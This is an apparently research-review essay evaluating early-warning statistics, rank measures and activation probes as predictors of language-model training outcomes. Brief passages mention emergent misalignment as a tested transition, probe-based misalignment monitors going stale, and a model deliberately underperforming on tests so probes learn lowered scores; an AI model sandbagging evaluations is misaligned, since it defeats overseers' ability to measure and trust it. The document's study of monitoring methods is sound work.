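Hennick and Corlouer tested the statistic on four known transitions: the learning of successive patterns by simple linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads (which let a model continue a repeated sequence), and emergent misalignment. They found that it rose before the change in each setting, with almost no tuning. But they knew when each transition occurred, and Howe points out that they give no lead time, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler signals. The method also depends on the probe set, because the statistic won't change if a new ability doesn't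 affect any of the examples in it.

### Leads without false-alarm rates

A lead time means little without a false-alarm rate, because an alarm that always sounds at step 1 has the longest possible lead time. Grokking experiments show how easily a long lead time can occur with a high false-alarm rate.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order of two training batches matters, which is a sign of curvature in the loss. On a task of translating commands into actions, this signal rose before grokking in all 11 runs where both were detectable, with a lead of up to 97% of the training time. The lead grew faster than the time to grokking $t$, in proportion to $t^{1.18}$, and this curve accounted for 99% of the variation.

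The curve is less informative than it seems, because an alarm that always went off at the same step would produce the same kind of curve. The signal rose between steps 700 and 3,000 in every run, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. If an alarm always went off at step 1,500, a run that grokked at step 3,000 would have a lead of 1,500 steps, and one that grokked at step 30,000 would have a lead of 28,500. The lead would grow 19-fold as the time to grokking grew 10-fold, an exponent of about 1.28. In two of Xu's runs with the same learning rate, the signal rose at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in modular-arithmetic runs that never grokked, enough to meet one of the two conditions for an alarm, a tenfold rise.

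*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses a true activation statistic. It groups held-out questions by their correct answer and divides the average squared distance between the groups' centres by the average squared distance of each question from its own group's centre. A high ratio means the activations already separate questions by answer. Over eight seeds, the ratio passed 2.5 times its baseline an average of 950 steps before grokking, with a standard deviation of 250. The size of the weights, a common alternative, changed about 450 steps after grokking.

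The lead is consistent, but all eight runs grokked, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. Golwala also dates grokking from when accuracy reaches 95%, so accuracy may already have been rising at the time of the alarm. Computing the statistic requires the correct answers to the held-out questions, and anyone who has those can compute the held-out loss just as easily. Golwala compared the ratio with the size of the weights and a smoothed gradient, which are easier to beat than held-out loss.

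Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, included runs that failed to grok. They tracked the probabilities a model gave the correct answers on 100 fixed questions, and raised an alarm when these stopped changing predictably. On 17 new runs, the AUROC was about 0.93. The alarm detected 4 of the 5 runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps (95% interval 142 to 2,426), but it also went off in 6 of the 12 that didn't. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected none of the runs that grokked.

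When Wang and colleagues fed hidden activations into the same method, it raised no alarm in any of four runs that grokked, while the version based on output probabilities raised an alarm in all four. They attribute the misses to the method, which was designed for single numbers rather than long vectors. Even so, a behavioural measurement that takes little compute outperformed an activation statistic in these runs.

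### A forecast with deliberate failures

Howe set out to score early warnings as one would score weather forecasts. The warning was for the ability to continue a repeated sequence: after "A B … A", the model should predict "B". Transformers do this with an induction head, which finds the earlier "A" and copies what followed it. The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which passes each token's identity to the next token. Howe measured how strongly each first-layer head attends to the previous token, and raised the alarm when any head's score reached 0.10.

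Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before this learning, and the rank correlation between the timing of the two was 0.977. A fixed forecast that used no measurements would have needed a window 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 runs. Using the alarm, Howe calibrated a window about 300 steps wide on 15 of the runs, and learning fell within it in all 15 other runs.

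With the best possible threshold, a rule based on training loss ranked the runs as well as the internal measurement did, with the same correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it was happening, which is why the score has to include lead time. The gradual improvement in copying before the sudden rise had almost no correlation with when the rise came. For this ability, then, the internal measurement gave useful advance warning that neither the loss nor a simple behavioural test provided.

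To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not acquire the ability. Ten saw text without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. None triggered the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without induction, and trained ten more models on text in that language without repetition. All ten triggered the alarm. The statistic measures a component that induction needs but that a model can also build for other reasons.

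These false alarms disappeared when the monitor was changed to also require a small improvement in copying at the same time as the internal signal, and the median lead in that language was 1,900 steps. The added requirement makes the monitor partly a behavioural test. The repaired monitor raised no false alarms in a total of 33 blocked runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% at the 95% confidence level.

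A generic statistic performed worse in Howe's own experiments on grokking. This label-free measure, based on the spectrum of the activations, at first showed a lead of 34,200 steps. But it gave false alarms in new runs, and it turned out to have been responding mostly to Howe's changes to the training method.

Howe also found the previous-token signal in public models. In five Pythia models, the signal was clearly present at about 1.1 billion tokens of training, when induction was still absent. Induction had appeared by the next checkpoint examined, at 2.1 billion. The signal also preceded induction in two generations of OLMo. Billa had a negative result on Pythia, and the most likely reason for the difference is that Howe knew what to look for. Because induction appeared between the same two checkpoints in all five Pythia models, they show the order of events but not whether the signal predicts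 differences in timing.

Even when the alarm works, it comes late. Across 80 runs, it went off after about 84% of the steps the model needed to acquire the ability. The delay was a constant 975 steps only under the original training settings, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it.

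## Experiments that vary how the models are trained

The lead time of Howe's alarm changed with the learning rate. A more basic problem is that a training setting can affect both a statistic and the model's performance, making the two correlate even though neither influences the other. To detect this, researchers train many models with deliberately varied settings and check whether the statistic still predicts performance after controlling for those settings.

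### When one setting explains both

*MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a paper on small reasoning models, describes four models pretrained with different learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step. All four then went through a second stage, called mid-training. The developers tested them before and after this stage on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

| Learning rate | MMLU before mid-training | RankMe before mid-training | MMLU after mid-training |
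|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 27.9% | 22.0 | 36.3% |
| 0.002 | 27.7% | 20.2 | 34.0% |
| 0.001 | 26.9% | 14.2 | 29.0% |
| 0.0004 | 27.5% | 7.8 | 27.6% |

The early scores are all close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they are of little use for predicting the later ones. RankMe has a correlation of 0.96 with the later scores, and the paper suggests that RankMe could serve as an early signal, though it calls the study preliminary. But the logarithm of the learning rate has a correlation of 0.97 with the same scores, and the developers knew the learning rate before training began. The higher rank may have helped the models learn during mid-training, or it may have been a side effect of the learning rate. The two explanations can't be separated with these four models, because rank and learning rate always rose together.

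Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, developed a way to separate the two. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings, and tested over 40 measures that might predict how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. For each setting $i$, they compared only networks that were otherwise identical and calculated Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Averaging $\tau$ over all values of the other settings gives $\psi_i$, and the final score is

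$$\Psi=\frac17\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i.$$

A measure that depended only on a network's number of layers, and was otherwise random, would get a respectable $\tau$ of 0.362 over all the networks together. Its $\Psi$ would be only 0.11, because it would carry no information about the other six settings.

Few measures do well when researchers test for this kind of consistency. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found none that predicted generalisation reliably in every environment it tested. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found that the trend in a weight statistic could reverse when they pooled networks of different depths. These studies used image networks, and many of their measures came from weights, so the studies are more useful as a guide to method than as evidence of how activation statistics behave in language models.

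### What the settings did to 108 language models

Kulkarni and colleagues applied this design to language models. They trained 18 variants at each of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings), and changed one group of settings at a time. The effects on the rank of the unembedding weights and on the rank of the last layer's activations were often different:

| Setting increased | Rank of unembedding weights | Rank of last-layer activations | Loss |
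|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, from 32 to 512 sequences | Rises | Hardly changes | Falls, then rises |
| Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step | Rises | Rises when decay is strong | Depends on model size |
| Learning rate | Changes little | Inconsistent | Depends on model size |
| Final learning rate, from 0 to 10% of the peak | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Training text, from 8 to 128 billion tokens | Rises | Inconsistent | Falls |

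The unembedding weights of the best models often had high rank, but so did those of many poor models. Among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the rank varied from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Larger batches reliably raised the rank, but beyond a certain batch size they also raised the loss.

Two of the rows change more than one thing at once. Models at all five batch sizes trained on 8 billion tokens, so those with the smallest batches received about 122,000 weight updates and those with the largest only about 7,600. A random matrix of this shape has a high effective rank, so the large-batch models may have kept a high rank partly because training moved them less from their random starting weights. In the last row, batch size rose 16-fold along with the amount of text, and the larger batches alone could explain the higher rank. The published list of settings includes the same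 baseline in all five groups, so the 108 models seem to cover only 84 distinct combinations of size and settings.

The effect of batch size may also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, studied Muon, which removes differences in gradient size so that every direction in a weight matrix moves equally fast. Small batches make the gradients noisy, and the noise brings some of those differences back. For example, if the gradients in two directions are 0.1 and 0.2, both directions move at a speed of 1 without noise. When noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added, the steps often point the wrong way, and the average speeds drop to about 0.08 and 0.16. The model therefore learns the direction with the larger gradient first, which favours low-rank solutions.

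Jacobs and Burkholz found that smaller batches lowered the effective rank of learned representations in both vision and language models. Kulkarni and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, so their result for activation rank may not hold for models trained with Muon.

### How much prediction remains

Kulkarni and colleagues then measured how well each rank predicted loss, first with no controls and then with increasingly strict ones. They used text similar to the training data and a collection of computer code, which served as unfamiliar text.

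| Rank correlation with loss | Weights, familiar text | Activations, familiar text | Weights, new text | Activations, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | −0.70 | 0.77 | −0.67 | 0.83 |
| Controlling for model size and amount of training text | −0.21 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Controlling for all training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Added $R^2$ on held-out models | −0.003 | 0.009 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

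Without controls, better models had a higher effective rank in their weights but a lower one in their activations, so selecting models by the two measures would have led to opposite choices. Both relationships almost disappeared after controlling for model size and the amount of training text. The last row shows how much adding each rank improved a prediction that already used size, compute and amount of text. Negative values mean the prediction became slightly worse.

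One control gave a different result. When Kulkarni and colleagues used a standard scaling law to remove the effects of model size and training text, the correlations on familiar text were still −0.72 for weights and 0.73 for activations. They conclude that the ranks capture something the scaling law does not. But the correlations were almost the same without the control, so it is more likely that the scaling law fitted such tiny models poorly and left most of the effect of size in place.

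Loss on familiar text predicted performance on new text much better than the ranks did. Models with a lower loss on familiar text also had a lower loss on code, in a nearly linear relationship, whatever their rank. The added $R^2$ in the table was calculated without loss among the other predictors, so the ranks failed an easier test than the one that matters in practice.

Two of the study's results give more support to using rank as a monitor. In the first, some of the smallest models, trained with little weight decay, had a good loss despite a very low rank. They deteriorated badly when Kulkarni and colleagues compressed them by storing each weight with fewer bits, so low rank was a sign of fragility that the loss before compression did not show.

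The second concerns activation rank, which improved predictions of loss after fine-tuning by 0.07 in $R^2$ for Python code and 0.03 for mathematical text. For mathematics, the correlation after controlling for all settings was −0.31, so higher rank went with lower loss. Kulkarni and colleagues do not consider the effect consistent enough to rely on, and so many comparisons would produce a few positive results by chance. The effect still deserves a follow-up, because pretraining loss did not reliably predict the outcome of fine-tuning either.

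The results within each model size are unclear. With training settings controlled, the correlation between weight rank and loss ranged from 0.02 in the smallest models to −0.48 in the largest. Kulkarni and colleagues mark only the −0.48 as significant at the 5% level, and even that is doubtful, because the usual formula gives a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10 with 18 models and four or five controls. They also point out that small models reach their best batch size sooner, so more of the small models had batches that were too large, which raises rank and worsens loss together. The strength of the correlation therefore depends partly on which batch sizes the researchers tried.

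### Does low rank make small models deteriorate?

Small Pythia models get worse late in training, which researchers call saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its last. In the small models, the singular values of the unembedding weights gradually became almost equal, then one suddenly grew much larger than the rest, at roughly the time performance fell. The last layer's activation vectors for different inputs also abruptly began to point in similar directions. The collapse in rank that Stecher and colleagues saw in the last layer of Pythia-160M may be part of the same decline, although the loss they measured was still falling at that point.

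Godey and colleagues argue that small models saturate because their activation vectors have too few dimensions to express all the different predictions that language requires. As evidence, they froze several larger models and trained new unembedding weights of limited rank on top. Predictions became noticeably worse when the limit was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. This shows that a strict limit on rank can worsen predictions, but it doesn't show that the late collapse caused Pythia's decline.

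Kulkarni and colleagues tested that with models of 14 million parameters:

| Model | Rank of unembedding weights | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Falls sharply | Gets worse |
| OLMo-14M, matched to Pythia-14M | No collapse | Does not get worse |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens and batches of 32 | Falls gradually to a low value | Does not get worse |

The matched OLMo model had the same configuration as Pythia except that its attention and feed-forward parts ran in sequence instead of in parallel. It kept both its rank and its performance, so saturation is not inevitable in a model this small, but this result can't show whether low rank causes the deterioration. The third model had low rank with no visible harm to its performance, which rules out the simplest explanation, that low rank in the unembedding weights is enough to make a small model deteriorate.

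A sudden collapse might still be harmful even if a gradual one is not. The third model might also have deteriorated with more text, since it saw less than 3% as much as Pythia, though it received a similar number of updates. Kulkarni and colleagues call low rank "neither necessary nor sufficient" to explain saturation, but these runs only show that it isn't sufficient, because the only model that deteriorated also lost rank. They suspect that the parallel design contributed to both problems, but a single pair of runs can't confirm this. They examined only the weights in these runs, so the change that Godey and colleagues saw in the activations could still be a warning sign. It would be useful only if it came before the rise in loss, which is visible without any internal measurement.

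### How good a rival is loss?

Loss is hardest to improve on as a predictor of performance when models share their training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relationship between training loss and loss on other tests depended mainly on the pretraining data, while model size and optimiser settings made little difference. Two models that reach the same loss on the same data should therefore perform about equally well. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) varied the batch size in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Benchmark results were noisy, but where they showed a clear best batch size, it was close to the one that gave the lowest validation loss (loss on text kept out of training).

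The relationship between loss and task performance is less dependable across different kinds of experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance was close to a linear function of loss in only 39% of cases. Zhang, Shah and colleagues (*Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, 2026) changed the optimiser and improved performance in robotics and text generation without consistently improving validation loss.

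A model with a lower validation loss can also perform worse after fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay in models of up to 4 billion parameters in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. One OLMo-2 model with the usual weight decay of 0.1 reached a validation loss of 2.609. Versions with 0.3 and 1.0 had higher losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

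Han and colleagues trained probes to identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the models' activations. Probe accuracy tended to rise with weight decay and correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning. However, models in the same group differed only in weight decay, so weight decay itself might predict performance just as well. The RankMe result in *MobileLLM-R1* has the same weakness. Han and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay lowered the rank of attention weights, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues found that it raised the rank of unembedding weights, so a change in rank can mean opposite things depending on which weights are measured.

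### Cheap indicators that use no activations

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested simple alternatives to loss. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining on 100 billion tokens with different training objectives, data and learning rates. They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they used an indicator measured before fine-tuning to predict which model would do better afterwards. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

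| Indicator before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with a retrieved document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing spans of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Commonsense questions, with worked examples | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Questions with a retrieved document, with worked examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Questions from memory, with worked examples | 44% | 45% | 47% |
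| Classifier combining all five, on held-out models | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, so choosing the model with the lower loss was worse than choosing at random. The cause is probably the training objective. Half of the variants trained at least partly on filling in missing spans, which tends to make a model worse at next-token prediction but better after fine-tuning. One model trained only on missing spans had a worse next-token perplexity than one trained only on next tokens, but after fine-tuning it scored 75.3% on commonsense reasoning, compared with 69.8% for the other. Differences in training settings can therefore mislead someone who relies on loss as easily as someone who relies on rank. Loss had an advantage in the 108-model study because the main models shared one objective and one body of text.

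The best single indicator overall was a short behavioural test in which the model saw five worked examples, then answered questions using a retrieved document. This test predicted results on all three kinds of task, including those without documents. Surprisingly, testing how well a model answered questions from memory did not help predict how well it would answer such questions after fine-tuning.

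The combined classifier was about 10% better than this test on commonsense reasoning and on questions answered from memory, but no better on questions with documents. The classifier was right about half the time for the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, and about 90% of the time for the fifth with the largest. Zeng and colleagues had to keep its top seven or eight candidates to be sure of including the best model.

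They tested no activation statistics. Judging by their results, a useful one would have to beat about 70–77% accuracy on its own, or improve the combined classifier on models not used to fit it. The 1,225 pairs come from only 50 models, so a gain of a few percentage points would not be convincing.

### What matched comparisons could still show

Controlling for training settings can hide a real effect of rank. If larger batches improved a model by raising its rank, a correlation that controlled for batch size would not show this. The near-zero correlations in the 108-model study therefore don't prove that rank has no influence on performance. Proving that would require changing the rank directly while keeping the settings fixed, which Kulkarni and colleagues recommend for future work. This matters less for prediction, because developers already know their settings and gain little from a statistic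 that only reflects them.

The models were also very small, and the activation measurements came only from the last token at the last layer. Activation rank in a middle layer, or a count of active features, might work better. Weight rank varied less with batch size in the larger models, so training settings may affect it less in models of practical size.

Differences in training settings matter less for monitoring, because a team usually follows one run or compares it with an earlier run of the same recipe. A different batch size or weight decay then can't explain an unexpected change in rank. But the learning rate usually changes during a run, and in the 108 models, how far it fell by the end affected the rank of both weights and activations. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same point in the same schedule. Testing whether chance differences in rank predict performance also requires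 repeated seeds, which Kulkarni and colleagues don't report.

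## Predictors fitted to early checkpoints and tested on later ones

A team can calibrate an activation statistic during training instead of guessing what it means. The team tests the model's behaviour at one checkpoint, fits a predictor of the test scores from the activations, and then uses the predictor in place of the test at later checkpoints.

A fitted predictor learns which activations go with correct answers and estimates a test score directly, unlike a raw statistic such as effective rank, which comes from a fixed formula and uses no information about the model's answers. But the predictor needs measured behaviour to learn from, and the relationship it learns may stop holding as training continues.

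### A probe that reads every layer

Liu and colleagues, whose method cut an evaluation from about an hour to three minutes, fitted their probe in three steps:

1. They gave almost 30,000 training questions to a checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B, eight times each. The share of correct answers became the question's label.
2. They trained a small decoder, itself a transformer, to predict this label from the activations that the checkpoint computes while reading the question, before it writes anything.
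3. They applied the decoder to separate test questions, first at the same checkpoint and then at later ones.

The decoder takes in the model's activations layer by layer:

$$Z^{(k)}=\mathrm{Decoder}^{(k)}\big(Z^{(k-1)}+W^{(k)}H^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $H^{(k)}$ holds the model's activations at layer $k$, $W^{(k)}$ is a learned matrix that converts them to the decoder's width, and $Z^{(k)}$ holds the decoder's activations. The decoder predicts the probability of a correct answer from the last token's vector in its final layer.

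To compute AUROC, Liu and colleagues counted a question as solved if at least half of the model's attempts were right. These are the averages over six benchmarks at step 800,000:

| Predictor | AUROC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to loss | 0.58 | 0.150 |
| Linear probe | 0.58 | 0.142 |
| Small adjustments to the model's own weights (LoRA) | 0.68 | 0.134 |
| Small decoder | 0.79 | 0.105 |

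The two weakest predictors are easy to beat. The fit to loss uses the model's loss on the text of each question, which is quite different from predicting a benchmark average from training loss. The linear probe averages predictions from every layer, so uninformative layers dilute the predictions of useful ones. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) instead chose the best layer by cross-validation, and their linear probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.85 on mathematics, though with other models.

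The decoder also worked on later checkpoints. One trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.76 at that step and 0.75 at the end of pretraining, compared with 0.78 at the end for one trained at step 1,400,000. The LoRA version's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the same period, probably because the weights it was adjusting kept changing. Results were similar for the larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, where a decoder trained at step 100,000 scored 0.75 at step 656,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness is an "invariant property" of the architecture.

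### Why a high AUROC can miss a decline

This stability could also arise if the predictor only tracks how difficult each question is. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and one checkpoint solves the 60 easiest while a later, damaged checkpoint solves only the 40 easiest. A predictor that gives each question the same rating at both checkpoints, with easier questions rated higher, has an AUROC of 1 both times. But its estimate of the average score stays the same, while the true average falls from 60% to 40%.

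Liu and colleagues' results on degraded checkpoints look very similar. The true score fell by about two-fifths, from 0.498 to 0.292, while the probe's predicted score fell only from 0.516 to 0.456, or 29% of the true drop. The probe's AUROC hardly changed.

The probe's error can also grow while AUROC holds steady. On Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, a probe trained at step 400,000 had a mean squared error of 0.080 at that checkpoint and 0.138 at the end of the run. A new probe trained at the end had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from using an old probe and the rest from the final checkpoint being harder to predict. A more recent probe, trained at step 1,194,000, had an error of 0.160 at the end, which was worse than the probe trained at step 400,000.

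To show that a probe tracks the model, researchers would have to compare predicted changes with actual changes, both on individual questions and across whole benchmarks. The obvious baseline is a forecast that nothing has changed since the last full test. Liu and colleagues suggest that in practice a team could train the probe on the benchmark questions it wants to monitor, with no separate test set. That would probably raise the AUROC, but the probe could then memorise each question's old success rate and so miss a decline.

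The pretraining evidence comes from three runs, two of OLMo-3 at different sizes and one of Apertus. Each probe was tested only on later checkpoints of the run it was trained on. These resemble the earlier checkpoints, so the results can't show whether a probe would work on a new run.

### Reading the model or reading the question

A predictor trained only on the text of the questions would show how much of a probe's success depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends such a baseline, built from features like length, subject and keywords, and notes that research on probes usually omits it. The subject–verb agreement study by He and colleagues did include controls for its probe, and probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers, stayed near chance. Liu and colleagues did not compare their decoder with a text-only predictor,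 so it is unclear how close to the 0.79 one would have come.

A baseline that doesn't use activations might have matched much of the predictor's performance. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted success from weighted word counts and from question length, without using the model's activations. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the linear probe was clearly better than word counts, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.64. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, question length alone scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. On programming problems, word counts scored up to 0.86, close to the best linear probe's 0.91.

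The baseline in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the model's output probabilities and six facts about each question, such as its length and the depth of the proof it required. Adding activations improved the prediction by only about 0.05, which counted as unresolved under the study's analysis plan, fixed in advance.

Activations also seem to represent how hard people find a question better than how well the model will do on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues used linear probes on competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a similar gap, with 0.88 for human difficulty and 0.58 for difficulty estimated from language models'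 attempts, although noise in those estimates may explain part of the gap. How hard people find a question doesn't change while a model trains, so a probe that relies on it can't detect whether the model is getting better or worse.

Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes, however, predicted a model's failures better than the human ratings did, so they must have picked up something specific to the model. That signal weakened when the model reasoned for longer. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 87% to 92%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Liu and colleagues' decoder did better on the reasoning version of OLMo-3, averaging an AUROC of about 0.8.

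### How probes go out of date

A probe can lose accuracy because the information it reads has disappeared, or because the model now represents that information differently. Comparing the old probe with a refitted one helps show which happened. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) made this comparison for a version of OLMo-3-7B during reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt paired several names with tasks and then asked about one name, and the probe had to recover the right task from the activations.

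The accuracy of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 86% to 71% over the training sequence. With probes refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell to 79%, so new labels recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. A misalignment monitor would need recalibrating for the same reason.

In a harder version of the task, the model's own accuracy fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 training steps, while refitted probes showed no detectable trend. The model apparently still had the information but used it less well, and a probe that checks only whether the information is present would miss the decline. Ravulapalli and Chadha say monitors based on probes need to be revalidated against the model's outputs after an update.

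Another experiment tested whether activations contain information that the model's output scores do not. It used two predictors to try to recover the right answers to the 193 questions that Pythia-1.4B got wrong at its last checkpoint. The predictor given the final activations did no better than the one given the model's scores for the 25 possible answers. With so few questions, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, output scores come from the same forward pass as activations, so they are an obvious first choice for tasks with short answers.

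### Predicting one skill from its neighbours

Another approach, from a different team than the decoder's, predicts a skill's whole learning curve from the curves of similar skills. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as making a noun plural, and 38 combined simple ones, such as making a noun plural and writing it in capitals ("child" becomes "CHILDREN"). The paper used about 20 checkpoints per model, up to the first trillion tokens of training.

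The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation, with multi-step arithmetic among the last. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 when a task counted as learned once accuracy passed 80%. It averaged only 0.50 when the threshold was 80% of each model's own best score. Composite tasks usually came no earlier than their components, but in 22 of 76 cases they did.

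A team could use this consistency without measuring activations by taking the order from an older model's test results and checking whether a new model is ahead of or behind schedule.

Liu, Sun and colleagues used function vectors to predict a curve from activations. A function vector summarises what a model computes when it performs a task. They gave the model prompts with worked examples, such as "run → running", kept only the prompts that it answered correctly, and averaged the activations at the last token before the answer. For eight of the nine models, they averaged the full activation vector at one layer, whereas the original method averages the outputs of a few attention heads with a strong causal effect on the task.

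They then left out one composite task $c$ at a time and predicted its accuracy at step $t$ from the other tasks' accuracies at the same step:

$$\hat a_c(t)=\sum_j w_j\,a_j(t),\qquad w=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_c.$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarities among the other tasks' function vectors, and $k_c$ contains their similarities to the vector for $c$. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Over 26 composite tasks, the mean $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

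This $R^2$ is a squared correlation, so it measures only whether two curves have the same shape. A predicted rise from 0% to 10% can have an $R^2$ of 1 with an actual rise from 0% to 90%. Because the correlation is squared, even a predicted fall could have an $R^2$ of 1 with an actual rise.

The study reports no score for a generic rising curve, but simple cases give a rough idea of it. A straight line has an $R^2$ of 0.75 with a sudden jump from 0 to 1 halfway through training, and 0.48 with a jump a fifth of the way through. Two gradual curves can match even better. If two skills level off exponentially, one making 63% of its progress in the first tenth of the run and the other taking three times as long to do so, their curves have an $R^2$ of about 0.8. Using either curve to predict the other would therefore do as well as most of the published predictions. The sample also favoured rising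 curves, because Liu, Sun and colleagues removed tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, most of which the models never learned.

The average absolute error, which was between 7 and 20 percentage points, is more informative. A generic curve might not do as well, since tasks level off at different heights. But many of the composite tasks closely resemble another task. When the held-out task was to translate French into English and capitalise the result, the predictor could still use the same task for Spanish. The predictor achieved an $R^2$ of 0.99 and an error under 2 points, but anyone could have chosen the Spanish curve from the task descriptions.

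When the predictor could use only simple tasks, which removed the siblings, the average error across models rose from about 11 to 24 points. The average $R^2$ barely reflected this large loss of accuracy, falling only from 0.75 to 0.69, and for two models $R^2$ rose.

The method also does not forecast later checkpoints, because predicting a task's accuracy at step $t$ requires the other tasks' measured accuracies at step $t$. It also needs prompts that the model has answered correctly, so it can't produce a function vector for a skill before the model has begun to acquire it. It could save only the effort of testing one short task after testing dozens of others.

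### What the savings amount to

Three minutes instead of an hour leaves out the preparation. For the base model, Liu and colleagues spent 5.9 hours collecting labels and 2.5 hours training the decoder. A full test took 0.78 hours and a probe reading 0.05, so the probe breaks even at the twelfth evaluation. These are the totals for 50 evaluations:

| Method | Total hours |
|---|---|
| Full test every time | 39 |
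| Probe, fitted once | 10.9 |
| Probe, refitted for every 10 evaluations | 44.5 |
| Random 28% of the test questions every time | 10.9 |
| Random 2% of the test questions every time | 0.8 |

Fitting the probe once takes much less time than running the full tests, but refitting it five times takes more. Using fewer labels would make refitting faster. With a fifth of the data, the probe's AUROC was almost unchanged on the MATH benchmark, but it fell from 0.78 to 0.63 on the programming problems in MBPP.

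Liu and colleagues compared their probe with a 2% sample, which they considered to need the same amount of compute. In their calculation, the preparation takes about as much compute as one full test, but by their own timings it takes nearly 11 times as much. On HumanEval, another programming benchmark, the probe's estimate was off by 0.026 and the sample's by 0.231. That difference is not decisive, because 2% of the 64 test questions is only one or two questions. On MMLU, where 2% is about 280 questions, the probe's estimate was off by 0.016 and the sample's by 0.032.

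In the time the probe takes, a team could run 28% of the test questions, and it need not spread them evenly across the benchmarks. MMLU supplies about four-fifths of the questions. If every question takes equally long, the team could run the other five benchmarks in full and about 1,400 MMLU questions. The typical sampling error on MMLU would then be about 0.01, which is smaller than the probe's error, and the other five would have no sampling error.

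The probe compares somewhat better with running a sample of the test when answers are long. For the reasoning version of OLMo-3, preparation took about 115 hours, and a sample using the same compute as the probe would be about 17% of the test. Taking more readings from a single fit also helps. With 500 readings of the base model, the sample would be about 9%.

### What still depends on behavioural tests

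These predictors all get their labels from behavioural tests, so they inherit the tests' weaknesses, such as benchmarks that models have nearly mastered and answers that nobody can grade reliably. If a model deliberately underperformed on these tests, the probe would learn to predict the lowered scores.

A probe could still make a small behavioural test more precise. The team would average the probe's predictions $\hat p_i$ over all $N$ questions, run the real test on a random sample of $n$ of them to get true success rates $p_i$, and correct the average by the difference:

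$$\hat s=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}(p_i-\hat p_i).$$

If the probe overestimates the score by 0.16, as it did on the degraded checkpoint, the second term removes that error on average. An ordinary test score on 200 questions has a standard error of at most 0.035, so those questions alone would have been enough to detect that checkpoint's drop of 0.206.

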